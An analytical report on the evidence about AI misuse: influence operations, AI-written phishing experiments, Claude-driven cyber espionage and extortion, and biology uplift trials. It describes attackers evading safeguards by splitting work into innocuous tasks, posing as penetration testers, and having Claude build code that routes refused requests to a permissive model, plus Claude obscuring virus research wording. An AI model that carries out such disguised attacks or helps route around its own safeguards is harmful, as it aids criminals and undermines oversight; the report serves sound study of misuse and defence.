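The Russians ran a supposed think tank called the Social Research Center. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that they hired people in Latin America who apparently did their research in good faith, without knowing who employed them. Much of what the centre published seems to have been these employees' original work. The operators used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. However, they mostly used it to write reports to their superiors, according to NPR's *OpenAI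 caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

Those reports claimed many successes, but the operators took credit for some events they'd had nothing to do with, so OpenAI warned against taking their claims at face value, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Reactions from people outside the operation are better evidence. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) describes two. In March, the news outlet Lupa Media reported on a video falsely claiming that Ecuador's government was recruiting citizens to fight for Ukraine. In May, during protests in Bolivia, the group released a fake recording of a water-company employee saying that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz, and the government issued a denial.

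The operators also said they had sent schools in Lima a forged official email about events about Ukraine. OpenAI found matching stories in the Peruvian and Polish press, some with a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament. It rated the operation Category Five, the highest rating it had given any operation it had disrupted. An official denial shows that a story worried the authorities, but not how many residents of La Paz believed it.

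The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and wrote long articles under their names about the war between the United States and Iran. They used ChatGPT to improve the articles and draft pitches to editors. OpenAI found almost 100 of the articles in about a dozen outlets. One of these was the community section of the American site Daily Kos, where staff do not review posts before they appear. One outlet had nearly two million Facebook followers, but Johnson notes that the stories often drew few comments or reactions. The operators also had ChatGPT write batches of social-media comments, which attracted even less attention. OpenAI rated the articles Category Four and the comments Category Two.

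The table compares seven of these operations by what they put out and how it reached people. Anthropic rated the first three and the fifth, and OpenAI rated the others.

| Operation | Output | Means of distribution | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| French advertising agency | At least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages | About 70 news sites of its own and more than 250 fake commenting accounts | Two |
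| Turkish company's platform for Malaysia | Rewritten news and fabricated dossiers | Its own news site and about 1,000 fake accounts | Two |
| Lone operator in Bangladesh | At least 300 false stories and 1,500 headlines | Videos on Facebook, YouTube and TikTok | Three |
| Promotion of the Burke Institute | Posts, replies and logos | Social-media accounts and Telegram channels | Three, at the lower end |
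| Russian operator in the Central African Republic | Daily scripts and posts | An FM station, Telegram channels and local news outlets | Four |
| Iranian invented journalists | Almost 100 articles | About a dozen existing outlets | Four |
| Russian front in Latin America | Forged documents, fake recordings and research | Social media, the local press and its own think tank | Five |

The ratings have little to do with how much an operation produces. The French agency produced nearly 9,000 articles and found almost no readers, while a few fakes in Latin America reached the news. OpenAI similarly concluded that, among the 30 influence operations it had exposed over two and a half years, those that got material into real media outlets tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts. Distribution was already the main obstacle in May 2024, when OpenAI first announced that it had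 removed such operations, according to Michigan Public's *In a first, OpenAI removes influence operations* (2024).

Anthropic often sees an operation while its operators are still building it, and it banned several before they could find an audience, so their low ratings may partly reflect early bans. The operators' own numbers can't resolve this uncertainty. The Malaysian platform's dashboard recorded millions of views for one official's account, but the platform existed partly to manufacture views, and Anthropic could not verify the figures.

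Even when real people view a campaign's material, the views don't show whether it changed their opinions. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, concludes that generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that whether the campaigns change what the public thinks remains uncertain.

### Experiments on phishing

*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) examines emails that a model tailors to a particular person using public social-media data. Its user study directly tested whether AI makes phishing emails more convincing. One group of participants rated 35 AI-written emails, while a comparison group rated phishing emails collected by the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body. Participants found the AI-written emails more realistic and less suspicious.

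The people who saw the AI-written emails scored slightly lower on a test of phishing knowledge (an average of 0.51, against 0.58 for the comparison group), which could account for a little of the difference in suspicion. A bigger problem is that the AI-written emails also differed in using details about the recipient, and those details seem to have mattered. Among the 35, suspicion fell as personalisation rose, with a rank correlation of −0.49 (zero would mean no relationship, and −1 a perfect inverse one). Seven of the ten most suspicious emails were weakly personalised, compared with two of the ten least suspicious. A patient human fraudster could have looked up the same details, though a model makes the tailoring less laborious. The experiment therefore shows the value of tailoring more clearly than the value of AI.

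The emails that aroused most suspicion were mainly scare messages, romantic lures and offers of something in return for a favour, which often come from strangers. That may help to explain why romance scammers hold long conversations with their targets. An affectionate message looks less odd from a familiar match on a dating app than from a stranger.

Participants in that study only rated emails, so it did not measure whether they would fall for them. *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025) tested this under more realistic conditions by sending one to three AI-written phishing emails to each of 108 older volunteers. The volunteers were recruited through a seniors' community and a seniors' computer club in California, and were told that the study concerned behaviour and emails. Anyone who clicked on a link reached a page explaining the study. Some volunteers clicked,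 and several later gave interviews about why. The study had no comparison group that received human-written emails, so it does not show whether those would have worked as well.

*Engineered Persuasion* (2026) isolates the effect of detail by comparing AI-written emails that contain four increasing levels of information about the recipient's workplace. Participants knew the phishing was simulated and reported what they would do, so the study can't provide a real click rate. It describes earlier findings on how persuasive AI-written phishing is as mixed. On this evidence, AI-written emails can deceive people and can look less suspicious than ordinary phishing, but it is still unclear how many additional victims they produce.

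### Whether it was already cheap

Fraudsters and propagandists did not need chatbots before 2022. Someone who wants to send a million identical emails has to write only one, which a person can do in ten minutes. *Evolution not revolution* quotes Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, who described what the company had found by October 2025 as "new tools to do the same old job". OpenAI's reports from that time describe criminals adding AI to their existing routines far more often than inventing new ones around it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) likewise describes people combining models with older tools such as websites and social-media accounts.

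The objection is strong for propaganda. OpenAI itself compared the two October operations to complex influence campaigns from before AI, with some of the work made easier. AI mainly reduced the Russians' paperwork, while the operations' success depended on unwitting employees, willing editors and well-timed fakes.

The objection is weaker for fraud that depends on conversation, because each victim takes up somebody's time. If a hired writer can send 1,000 messages a day, the dating-app studio would have needed about 169 writers working every day to match the 2.36 million messages Claude wrote in two weeks. They would all have needed good English and the ability to remember which of 4,700 people they were pretending to be. A small studio could hardly have employed that many people without being noticed. A model also lets fraudsters reach victims whose languages they don't speak, which previously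 required hiring someone who did.

None of these cases compares the results with what the same people would have done without the model, so the saving in labour does not establish uplift. Anthropic discusses uplift in terms of speed, scale and depth, and its figures for the dating apps establish the scale well, but some of the 25,000 people might have met a human scammer on another app instead. Labour can also be very cheap. If the workers in Poipet were captives, as OpenAI's evidence suggests some may have been, their bosses, who also used ChatGPT, were already getting messages written for little more than the cost of the workers' food.

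## Cyberattacks split into ordinary coding tasks

Someone breaking into a computer network needs many pieces of code and has to keep deciding what to do next, whereas a fraudster can use a chatbot's message straight away. Much of the work of a break-in is ordinary programming. A program that copies thousands of files to another machine may be used for backup or theft, depending on who owns the files. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) notes that attackers, like everyone else, most often use language models for research and troubleshooting.

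Defenders, meanwhile, make requests that look hostile. Companies hire penetration testers to attack their systems and report the weaknesses. A programmer who has fixed a flaw may want a working attack to test the fix. These requests are clearly dual-use, because an intruder may need exactly the same code.

Europol had split tasks in mind when it wrote about malicious code. These tasks cause the opposite difficulty, because little in them looks hostile. Good programmers routinely divide a project into small parts, so a user who asks for one part at a time is behaving normally.

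A company can do better by judging requests together instead of one at a time. Suppose that one user in 10,000 is planning an attack, and that attackers send a certain kind of request 1.5 times as often as other programmers do. One such request is almost no evidence. But if each request counts as separate evidence, then after n of them

odds that the user is an attacker = (1 ÷ 9,999) × 1.5ⁿ.

The chance is about 1 in 6,700 after one request, 1 in 174 after ten and 1 in 4 after twenty. Real requests overlap, so the evidence would build up more slowly, and the calculation works only if the company can connect the requests. It also compares attackers with programmers in general. A penetration tester may send all the same requests as an attacker. The factor is then 1 instead of 1.5, and the company cannot tell the two apart however many requests it sees.

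### The 832 banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines what attackers ask for. It covers 832 accounts that Anthropic, the researchers' employer, banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators had found the accounts. Anthropic also banned other accounts, but the researchers kept only those with enough detail to classify.

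They summarised each account's activity and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' behaviour into broad goals, such as stealing data, and the techniques used for each. This gave them 13,873 observations of 482 techniques, covering all 14 goals in the catalogue.

They then gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, made up of three parts:

score = threat posed by the user + model's contribution to the harm + actual or potential impact.

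Traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply their parts, so a zero in any part makes the total zero. Guru and colleagues add the parts together instead, because they wanted to notice, for example, a user who had built working malware but had no known victim. The score therefore measures how worrying an account is. It doesn't estimate the chance that an attack will succeed or the damage it has done.

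Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that 560 of the 832 accounts (67.3%) used AI to prepare attacks, for example by writing malware. Only 54 (6.5%) used it to move through a network they had already breached. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Over the same period, the use of AI to find valid user accounts inside a breached network rose by 8.9%, while its use for phishing fell by 8.6%. Attackers seem to have increasingly used Claude after breaching a network.

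The rise from 33% to 56% must be mostly from low risk to medium, which makes it less alarming than it sounds. The American telecommunications company Verizon analysed 11 months of the same data, covering 793 accounts, for its annual study of data breaches. That study, *2026 DBIR* (2026), puts fewer than 1% of those accounts in the high or critical categories. Guru and colleagues also acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise.

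They found that accounts using AI to move through breached networks had an average score of 56.4, against 46.8 for the whole sample, and that no other technique distinguished high-risk accounts as well. This may partly result from how the score is defined, since it includes the model's contribution and the potential impact, both of which are likely to be larger when an attacker is already inside a network.

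The least skilled users used about 16 techniques on average, and the most skilled about 20. The correlation between skill and the rest of the risk score was only 0.28, so skill accounted for about 8% of the variation. Anthropic takes this as a sign that AI can now do technical work that attackers once had to do themselves.

That may be right, but the number of techniques doesn't measure how well anyone carried them out. A beginner can ask for help with 16 and fail at most of them. Guru and colleagues suggest that this breadth might have indicated a well-resourced operation five years ago, but they have no comparable figures from then, so the study doesn't establish that the gap between beginners and experts has narrowed.

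A sample of 832 detected accounts from one company also can't show how many criminals use AI, what share of cyberattacks involve it, or what happens on other companies' models and on open-weight models. The researchers had no comparison group working without AI, so they couldn't measure how much it helped the attackers. The sample probably includes too few attackers who split their work into ordinary coding tasks, because their purpose is harder to see. An attacker who divided a project so well that nothing looked suspicious would be unlikely to be banned, and if Anthropic did ban the account, it might contain too little evidence of an attack to classify.

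### From advice to carrying out attacks

When a chatbot writes code, the user has to run it, see what went wrong and decide what to try next. An agent is a model that does more of this itself. It works in a loop, using other software, examining the results and choosing its next step with little human input. In an extortion case Anthropic identified in June 2025, Claude already took part in break-ins, but people still directed the operation.

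By September people were doing much less of the work. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that used Claude to target about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored the group, and confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

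The attackers divided the work into tasks that each looked legitimate and falsely claimed to work for a security firm testing its clients' defences. Claude carried out the tasks without recognising their purpose. Safety training was of limited help because real penetration testers could truthfully give the same explanation.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps, such as moving from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them. In one example, Claude worked for between one and four hours while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings. Anthropic estimates that people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign.

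The percentage measures effort rather than importance, since these few decisions determined whom the group attacked and what it kept. Claude also made mistakes that a competent human intruder would have been less likely to make. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented publicly available information as secret, so the attackers had to check its claims. Anthropic called these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

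Claude's safeguards had failed to recognise the individual tasks as harmful, but Anthropic eventually detected the group through its sustained activity. At its busiest, the operation sent thousands of requests, often several a second. After detecting the campaign, Anthropic spent ten days working out its extent, banning accounts as it found them and notifying victims. Judging requests together can reveal an attack that is missed when each is judged alone, but in this case the group had already breached some organisations.

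Anthropic reported in September 2026 that this way of working had spread to every class of attacker it investigated. One case involved a Russian-speaking operator whose methods and targets were consistent with Russian state espionage. Anthropic found more than 20 targets, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, including ministries, embassies and makers of drones or drone parts. The operator used AI at every stage, from choosing whom to deceive to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. Its AI agents also rewrote malicious programs that security software had begun to detect. Attackers used to need time and skilled people to replace a detected program, so detection now helps defenders less.

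In another set of cases, criminals stole data and threatened to publish it unless the victims paid. Anthropic suspects they were affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for this kind of extortion. One of them breached a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. In a different attack, the criminals stole data in bulk only hours after first gaining access. They often gave an agent a general goal and left it to work out the details of systems they may not have understood themselves.

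An agent with a general goal processes much more of an attack than a chatbot that writes one piece of code, so a model or a monitor should have a better chance of recognising the harm. But Rodríguez and colleagues found that models refuse less often when they can act through tools, even though they still represent the request internally as harmful. Agents may make attacks easier to recognise without making models more likely to refuse. Anthropic's accounts of these cases don't settle whether this is so, because they include little about what Claude recognised while it was working.

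More autonomy also doesn't necessarily mean more harm. A person still made each targeting decision in the Russian-linked case, and Anthropic says a person directed every step of the operations behind several of the most serious break-ins in its September report. Across the cases, people kept control of choosing targets, reviewing results and making money from what they had stolen. Autonomy mainly let them attack more organisations at once and at lower cost.

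*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public database, gives a rough picture of the trend outside one company. It collects published reports of attacks in which somebody states or credibly suspects that the attackers used AI. The table separately shows the attacks in which AI ran at least part of the operation rather than only assisting a person.

| Year | Reported attacks | AI ran at least part of the attack | Share |
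|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 | 0% |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 | 16% |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 | 45% |

These figures count only attacks that people noticed and wrote about. Security firms have looked harder for AI since the espionage case, and an attack by an agent is more newsworthy than one in which a criminal asked a chatbot for help. The database also includes frauds that used cloned voices and faked video calls, and only 57 of its 289 entries have reports from two or more independent publishers. Still, the rise from none in 2024 to 79 in less than 11 months is too large to dismiss as a change in what people look for and report, especially as governments have begun to report such attacks themselves.

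### Beginners and experts

In 2023, Europol expected chatbots' ability to write code to be especially useful to criminals with little technical knowledge. It also expected more advanced criminals to use chatbots to refine or automate their methods.

The second forecast has held up well. The Chinese and Russian-linked groups were experienced, and they used AI to do more of what they already knew how to do. Google Threat Intelligence Group likewise describes a North Korean group that sent thousands of repetitive requests to analyse known flaws and test ways of exploiting them. A skilled person could have done any one of these analyses, but doing thousands by hand would have been impractical.

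There is less evidence about beginners. Anthropic writes that sophisticated attacks "no longer require sophisticated attackers". Its best example is a French-speaking activist who, apparently working alone, targeted 42 political parties, media organisations and other bodies, mostly in Europe, and got into at least 14 of them. A single amateur could hardly have managed that a few years earlier. But the activist also built custom software and used a previously undocumented flaw, and Anthropic doesn't establish how much of this they could have done without Claude.

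The same problem arises with a group in China that included two undergraduates studying computing and communications, one of whom had interned at a security company. People like this are junior but not beginners in Europol's sense. They know what a working attack looks like and can tell when a model has made something up, which mattered a good deal in the 2025 espionage case. A beginner might not notice that half the passwords in a report were made up.

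So there is good evidence that AI helps experts do more, but the evidence that it turns beginners into capable attackers is mostly suggestive. None of these investigations tested people of different skill levels with and without a model, which would be needed to show which group gained most. Anthropic also chose its September cases because they were notable, which favours people who succeeded and may leave out many beginners who asked Claude for help and got nowhere.

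### Evidence from outside the AI companies

Verizon's breach study is only partly independent of Anthropic's evidence, because its section on attackers' use of AI relies on accounts that Anthropic banned. Verizon's own breach records come from other sources, so they provide a partial check on conclusions drawn from those accounts.

Phishing made up 44% of the network break-in methods that the banned users had sought help with. But Verizon found that phishing's share of actual break-ins had barely changed in several years. That share should have risen if AI had made phishing much more effective against organisations. The study doesn't cover fraud against individuals, where fluent messages may matter more.

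Exploiting software flaws accounted for 32% of the banned users' requests for help with getting into systems, and Verizon found it in 32% of breaches, up from 18% in the previous year's report. According to Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), software flaws overtook stolen passwords and other credentials as the most common starting point for the first time in the study's 19 years. The company says attackers are using AI to exploit known flaws within hours instead of months. But the breach records don't show how much of the increase AI caused, and slow repairs by the victims could account for some of it.

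Verizon also asked whether AI was helping attackers do anything unusual. For each technique in Anthropic's data, it counted the malicious programs and attack tools already known to use that technique. The median was 55, and fewer than 2.5% of the techniques had one known example or none. Verizon concluded that AI was mainly automating familiar methods, which defenders already knew how to detect, but warned that this judgement might be out of date by the time the study appeared.

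In May 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group reported attack code for a previously unknown flaw, the first such code that it believed criminals had developed with AI. Google inferred this from the code's style and contents, which included explanatory notes like those models write and a severity score that the model had apparently invented. The criminals had planned to use the code on a large scale, and Google may have stopped them by finding it first. The group in China that included the two undergraduates also used Claude to look for unknown flaws, and one of the group's automated processes found more than a dozen possible ones in a month.

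Most attacks still don't need anything so new. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen a marked increase in AI-assisted attacks since September, but that none of the weaknesses involved were new. The agency said the attackers' software gave them no capability that a typical attacker lacked, yet it also described an uplift. Both can be true if the uplift is in speed, persistence and cost. A forgotten password that might have gone unnoticed for years is much more dangerous when a machine can search for it cheaply all day.

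The British agency's evidence also suggests a limit to what refusals can achieve. The agency attributed the rise largely to freely available attack software, designed by security professionals for legitimate testing, combined with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. An attacker who runs an open-weight model doesn't have to get past the safeguards of a company like Anthropic, because the company never sees the requests.

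The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) describes the first five attacks that Swiss authorities confirmed had used AI agents. Four succeeded, two of them against critical infrastructure. These five cases can't establish a success rate because failed attacks are easier to miss.

### What defenders gain

Defenders can use the same abilities to find flaws before attackers do. Google has agents that search software for weaknesses and others that repair them, and Anthropic used Claude to analyse the enormous amount of data from the 2025 espionage campaign. Refusing all requests that resemble attacks would hinder this work, and determined attackers could switch to an open-weight model. Anthropic has responded by sending some of the riskier dual-use requests through a programme that verifies defenders.

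After a defender finds a flaw, though, someone has to repair it without breaking anything else, and then every organisation that uses the software has to install the repair. Verizon found that even companies with mature development processes typically took six to seven months to fix half of the flaws in the three most common categories. An attacker needs only one unrepaired flaw. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, November 2026) described an automated system that, without any human input, attacked flaws for which repairs already existed. AI that finds flaws faster will help defenders only if they can also repair them faster.

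Guru and colleagues expect capable AI to benefit defenders more than attackers in the long run. Anthropic sells such AI and has an interest in this being true, but the argument is reasonable, because developers can search new code for flaws before anyone else has access to it. A senior official at the British agency expects attackers to gain more in the near future, since automated defences aren't yet reliable enough to work alone. For now, attackers' agents make so many attempts that they are easy to detect, and Martin quotes the agency as saying that standard security practices can prevent nearly everything it has seen.

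## Biological research with peaceful and harmful uses

A disease that spreads from person to person could kill millions, whereas a fraud or a network break-in usually has a limited number of victims. In 2023, researchers who study biological threats feared that chatbots would help attackers overcome their lack of expertise, one of the main things holding them back. A beginner who usually can't call a virologist to ask why an experiment failed could ask a chatbot as often as necessary.

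OpenAI's red team found that many of GPT-4's answers about weapons were vague or wrong, but models soon improved. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 reports that the company could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people develop such weapons, and that it released the model with stronger safeguards.

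### Requests that a model understands but cannot judge

Someone who asks how a bird virus might adapt to mammals could be designing a vaccine, looking for early signs of a pandemic or working on a weapon, and a good answer would be the same for all three. A model could fully understand this dual-use request, and know how someone might abuse the answer, but still be unable to tell which purpose the person has.

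People who ask a chatbot for help with research may not know that it has a harmful purpose. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, a Soviet weapons programme that employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive science. If a chatbot had asked one of them what an experiment was for, they would have given a sincere but misleading answer.

Anthropic also argues that openly malicious users are often not very sophisticated, since they do not try to hide what they are doing. A filter for stated intent will therefore tend to catch the people least able to carry out an attack.

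### What Anthropic found in five cases

Anthropic's September 2026 report includes five cases of scientists using Claude for research that could support biological weapons. Anthropic believes it is the first private company to publish such evidence. It withheld the names of the countries and institutions and did not claim that the scientists intended harm.

In May 2026, an Anthropic classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to make the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade the immune system. This is gain-of-function research, which genetically alters an organism to give it a new or stronger property. Such research can help scientists develop vaccines and treatments, and chikungunya has no licensed treatment. Anthropic became more suspicious because the application seemed to come from civilian researchers but placed the work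 at a military institute.

The classifier blocked every exchange connected with the grant application. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that dozens of life scientists used to reach Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it, and banned the accounts. The operator was back within days, and then set up the platform to use another company's more permissive model for requests that Claude would refuse. Claude wrote much of the code for this, because the operator had presented the job as a way to reduce over-refusal. The virus research covered by the application also continued, and Claude later helped edit some of its results, which described the changes to the virus in more reassuring terms.

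In the second case, a researcher outside the United States was studying how bird flu adapts to mammals and causes severe disease beyond the lungs and airways. This knowledge could help scientists recognise a dangerous natural strain early, but could also help someone create a dangerous strain. Anthropic points out that the work itself also creates a risk of laboratory accidents.

The researcher had a credible institutional background and exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models block this kind of work, so the exchanges all took place on Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which are in its weakest class. Anthropic estimated that the uplift was limited, mainly clerical help with data analysis, study design and ideas. Study design sounds like more than clerical work, and Anthropic has an interest in finding that its safeguards limited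 the damage. But the estimate is consistent with the company's view that neither model can do expert-level biology.

In the other three cases, Anthropic's classifiers allowed most of the work. One customer of an unauthorised reseller used Claude Opus 5, a much more capable model, to draft an entire grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and experimental design. The application was about how orthopoxviruses, the group that includes the smallpox virus, evade the immune system. Its explicit aim was to weaken a virus, which is partly why the classifiers allowed it, but the findings could also help someone preserve or strengthen a virus's ability to evade the immune system.

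Another researcher used Claude to build a catalogue of venom components and a system for designing new ones. The stated goal was to find painkillers, antidepressants and other medicines, but the catalogue also covered components that could cause paralysis. In the last case, a researcher redesigned toxins by computer for a national research programme, mostly with medical aims, and told Claude to describe some of the substances vaguely in progress reports. That could be a sign of a weapons programme, but scientists also have ordinary reasons for being discreet about unpublished work.

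Anthropic had intended its classifier to largely allow work like the venom and toxin projects. It designed the classifier to stop novices from getting information that would enable them to acquire known, potentially catastrophic weapons. The users in these projects were trained scientists working on new compounds that cannot spread from person to person.

These three cases may not have been recognition failures, because Anthropic could not establish that the work was part of something harmful. Anthropic writes that nobody can reliably identify a user's intent in highly technical dual-use areas, so a classifier alone cannot both allow the benefits and prevent the harm. It concludes that the most capable models should offer this kind of help only through trusted access.

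A stricter classifier would have blocked a lot of legitimate science. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to state institutions it considers adversarial, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian work. It describes the five cases as evidence that state-linked scientists want to use its models for dual-use research, not of an imminent threat. Gounder (2026), a physician, is more pessimistic in *Anthropic report*, pointing out that Anthropic's restrictions were voluntary and that no legal safeguards back them.

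### Trials of written work

The five cases have no comparison group, so they can't establish uplift. Since 2024, researchers have run several trials that do have a comparison group. Most tested what people could write or work out at a computer.

The 2024 trials are now mainly of historical interest because they used models several generations old. RAND, an American research institute, asked 36 people with varying expertise to plan a biological attack, some using a model and others only the internet. The two groups' plans were about equally good. OpenAI gave a similar test to 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, biologists with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant.

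Anthropic's 2025 trial was even smaller. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes groups of eight to ten people who had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The uplift was notable enough to contribute to Anthropic's decision to strengthen Opus 4's safeguards, but the groups were too small for a precise estimate.

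Later trials found clearer gains. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a trial in which non-experts tried to write instructions for a virology experiment. The odds of writing feasible instructions were 4.7 times as high for those with a model as for those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

Odds ratios can sound more dramatic than they are. The odds of success are

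odds = chance of success ÷ chance of failure.

Multiplying the odds by 4.7 would raise a success rate of 5% to about 20%, or a success rate of 40% to about 76%, so the rate itself increases by a factor of less than 4.7.

The same caution applies to the most detailed trial of this kind, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), which tested 57 biology novices on eight sets of difficult problems. Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between having access to models and having only the internet. The other 47, who had a background in science or engineering and could program, were each assigned to one of these conditions, typically for a single long task. Participants had up to 13 hours for the most demanding tasks.

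Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this figure too is an odds ratio. Average accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, roughly a three-and-a-half-fold increase. That is a large improvement, although participants got most of the answers wrong with or without a model.

With models, the novices also outscored experts on three of the four problem sets that had expert results. But the experts had no models and only 15 to 30 minutes per question. On most sets, the best model scored higher alone than the novices did with its help, which suggests that the novices often didn't know when to trust it.

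Participants with models did better on seven of the eight sets. The exception was a virology task for which everyone received the most important published paper. Those with models averaged 0.534 and those without averaged 0.582, a difference small enough to be chance. This suggests that models help partly by finding the right publication, which a determined person might manage anyway. But the evidence is weak, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions for this task and some models refused to help.

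Zhang and colleagues also conclude that safeguards barely hindered the novices, because 89.6% of those with access to models gave no indication of difficulty in getting past them. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because some of these participants may never have encountered the safeguards. The questions they put to the models came from biology tests rather than from a plan for an attack.

Anthropic has tested people with much more training. In its 2026 trials with PhD-level biologists, participants with a model scored an average of 64% of the available marks, compared with 37% for those with only the internet. *RSP Evaluations*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that participants using this model made an average of 4.3 critical errors in a virology task, compared with 6.6 for those using the older Opus 4.6. Participants using Opus 4.5, an even older model,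 averaged 5.6, so newer models don't always help more. No participant produced a complete set of instructions.

Anthropic also had biologists plan a catastrophic attack. According to *CB Threat Models*, another part of that summary, expert graders found no plan that both benefited greatly from the model's help and could credibly have been carried out.

### Trials in the laboratory

Instructions are only useful to someone who can follow them. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial to test this. In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. It randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without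 safety classifiers.

The participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They received training only in safety and the use of language models. Active Site gave them goals instead of instructions, and they had to work out which materials to use. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The assessors didn't know which group a sample came from.

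Four people with models (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five people without them (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with models having no effect, making success much less likely, or making it more than twice as likely.

The trial was much less informative than its designers had hoped. They had chosen the number of participants expecting success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. So few participants succeeded that a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

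The group with models did somewhat better on other measures. In that group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without models, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap was larger and statistically significant. Participants with models also got further through most of the individual steps. After seeing the low success rates, the researchers combined the results of all five tasks in the trial (the other two were measuring small volumes of liquid and quantifying genetic material). They estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* calls this pattern a positive trend, which is fair if "trend" isn't taken to mean an established effect.

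Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because some techniques are easier to copy from a video than from a description. Over the eight weeks, participants with access to models became less convinced that the models were useful, while those without access became more convinced that models would have helped them.

One explanation for these results is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the know-how people acquire by doing something rather than reading about it. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) give another. They examined participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models, concentrating on the DNA task. For this task, participants had to choose the right components and method before starting the practical work, which they could do entirely at a computer.

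In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people with models who requested materials asked for the right ones. Only 12 of them succeeded, so practical skill seemed to be the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested several components and later used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 people used suitable components and a suitable method in their final attempt. Twelve successes out of 29 is 41%, about twice the rate implied by the original figures. Models often gave participants bad advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes.

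If all 60 had received good advice and 41% had succeeded, about 25 people would have completed the DNA task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who made the right choices may also have been better at the practical work. Those who completed the task would still have had to produce the virus. But the calculation shows why a trial of mid-2025 models may be a poor guide to what people could do with models available at the end of 2026.

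AISI has also reported that novices can succeed at difficult laboratory tasks when they have a model, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. This doesn't establish uplift unless we know how often similar people succeed with only the internet. More determined participants may also have been more likely both to ask the model questions and to succeed. Hong and colleagues found no link between how heavily people used models and whether they succeeded at growing cells.

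### How much a lack of knowledge limits attackers

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance* and *LLM Novice Uplift*, which both appeared in February 2026, measure different things, so their results seem at first to conflict. A model could greatly improve what people write while barely changing what they can make. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary on the two, calls them the most rigorous attempts yet to ground the subject in evidence and argues that they are best read together.

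People who see a serious rise in risk expect the improvement in writing to carry over to the laboratory. Models have become very good at diagnosing failed experiments, and AISI found that the best ones scored almost 90% higher than human experts on its troubleshooting questions. Some can also interpret photographs of an experiment, which helps a beginner who can't describe what went wrong.

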